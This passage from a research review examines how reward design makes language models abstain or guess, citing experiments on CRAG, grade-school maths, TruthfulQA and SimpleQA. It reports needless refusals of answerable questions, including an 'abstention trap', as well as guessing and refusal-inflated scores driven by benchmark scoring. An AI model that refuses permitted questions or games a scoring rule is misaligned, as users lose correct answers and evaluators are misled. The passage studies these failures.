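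### Needless refusals

A model can avoid every error by never answering, so a drop in hallucination is hard to interpret without knowing how many right answers were lost. In the table, switching from the two-level to the three-level reward raised abstention by 48.5 points, while wrong answers fell by 42.8 points and right answers by 5.7. With documents available, about a fifth of the extra abstentions replaced right answers.

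The cost rises with the reward for abstaining. Wei and colleagues varied that reward on CRAG, with documents available:

| Reward for abstaining | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| +0.5 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to zero removed seven wrong answers for every right one. Raising it further removed more right answers than wrong ones. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which moderate rewards reduced accuracy least in larger models.

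Abstention can also spread to questions that a model answers well. The supervised model that had learned to say "I don't know" from CRAG abstained on 91.3% of grade-school mathematics problems, and its accuracy there fell from 83.0% to 2.4%. The model trained with the three-level reward, which uses negative examples, abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. It may have abstained less often because its reward depended on what it could currently do, whereas the supervised labels were fixed in advance.

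Reinforcement learning can also make a model abstain too often. According to *KARL* (2026), groups of sampled answers that contain only errors and abstentions dominate early abstention training, and GRPO rewards abstaining in every such group. The model can then fall into an "abstention trap" before it has found the right answers it is capable of. *KARL* proposes letting the model explore what it knows before training it to abstain. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a related problem in models that search for information, where refusing takes less work than searching. Its method lowers the reward for refusing a question as the model's success rate on that question rises.

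A poor checker has a similar effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model checker with simple rules, the model abstained on about 96% of questions and got almost none right. Such rules may well reject right answers in unexpected wording, which would penalize the model for answering correctly and encourage it to abstain.

### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists because most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining, so developers who compete on these benchmarks have a reason to prefer a model that always guesses over one that admits uncertainty.

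Their survey covers scoring rules but doesn't measure how much those rules influence developers. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, using such a rule as the training signal, in the form of a two-level reward, eliminated abstention. The resulting model was more accurate than the one trained with a three-level reward (36.7% versus 31.0%) but gave three times as many wrong answers. Accuracy alone doesn't capture that difference, and neither do the multiple-choice tests in the Likra experiments, because they require an answer to every question.

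Giving refusals full credit can inflate truthfulness scores. In Sheng and colleagues' test of written answers to TruthfulQA, contrasting a 13-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one produced the highest truthfulness score, 70.2%. But 30% of the responses were refusals, which the judge tended to count as true, and only 42.3% of the answers were informative.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions of existing tests. A right answer would earn one point, an abstention zero, and a wrong answer would lose t / (1 − t) points. The penalty would be 1 point at a target of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. Answering would then raise the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds t.

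*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) reports training a single model to follow such targets. An earlier attempt had failed, which the researchers attributed to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the group with two abstentions and six errors, each abstention is weighted +1.73 and each error −0.58, whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects the weights only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and those were rare. The researchers removed the division and, as training went on, scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep the largest penalties from dominating.

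As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which their four-billion-parameter model abstained rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. When they told it to answer everything, it scored 57.4%, compared with 58.2% for a model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, so it had lost little knowledge by learning to abstain.

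This kind of training can also repair calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so after it, according to OpenAI measurements reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. In He and colleagues' tests, the ordinary model fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 4.9 percentage points, and the model trained this way by 1.3. *CalibraRL* (2026) instead bases the penalty on the model's confidence in its wrong answer and reports better calibration and higher precision than *TruthRL*.

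The improvement almost disappeared on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts on which the four-billion-parameter model knew only about 5% of the answers. Its accuracy fell short of the target by 38.1 points on average, compared with 38.9 for the ordinary model. Its losses under the penalty scheme were half as large because it answered fewer questions, but it was hardly better at choosing which ones to answer. He and colleagues attribute errors on such tests mainly to missing knowledge, which leaves few correct answers for a confidence target to separate from wrong ones.
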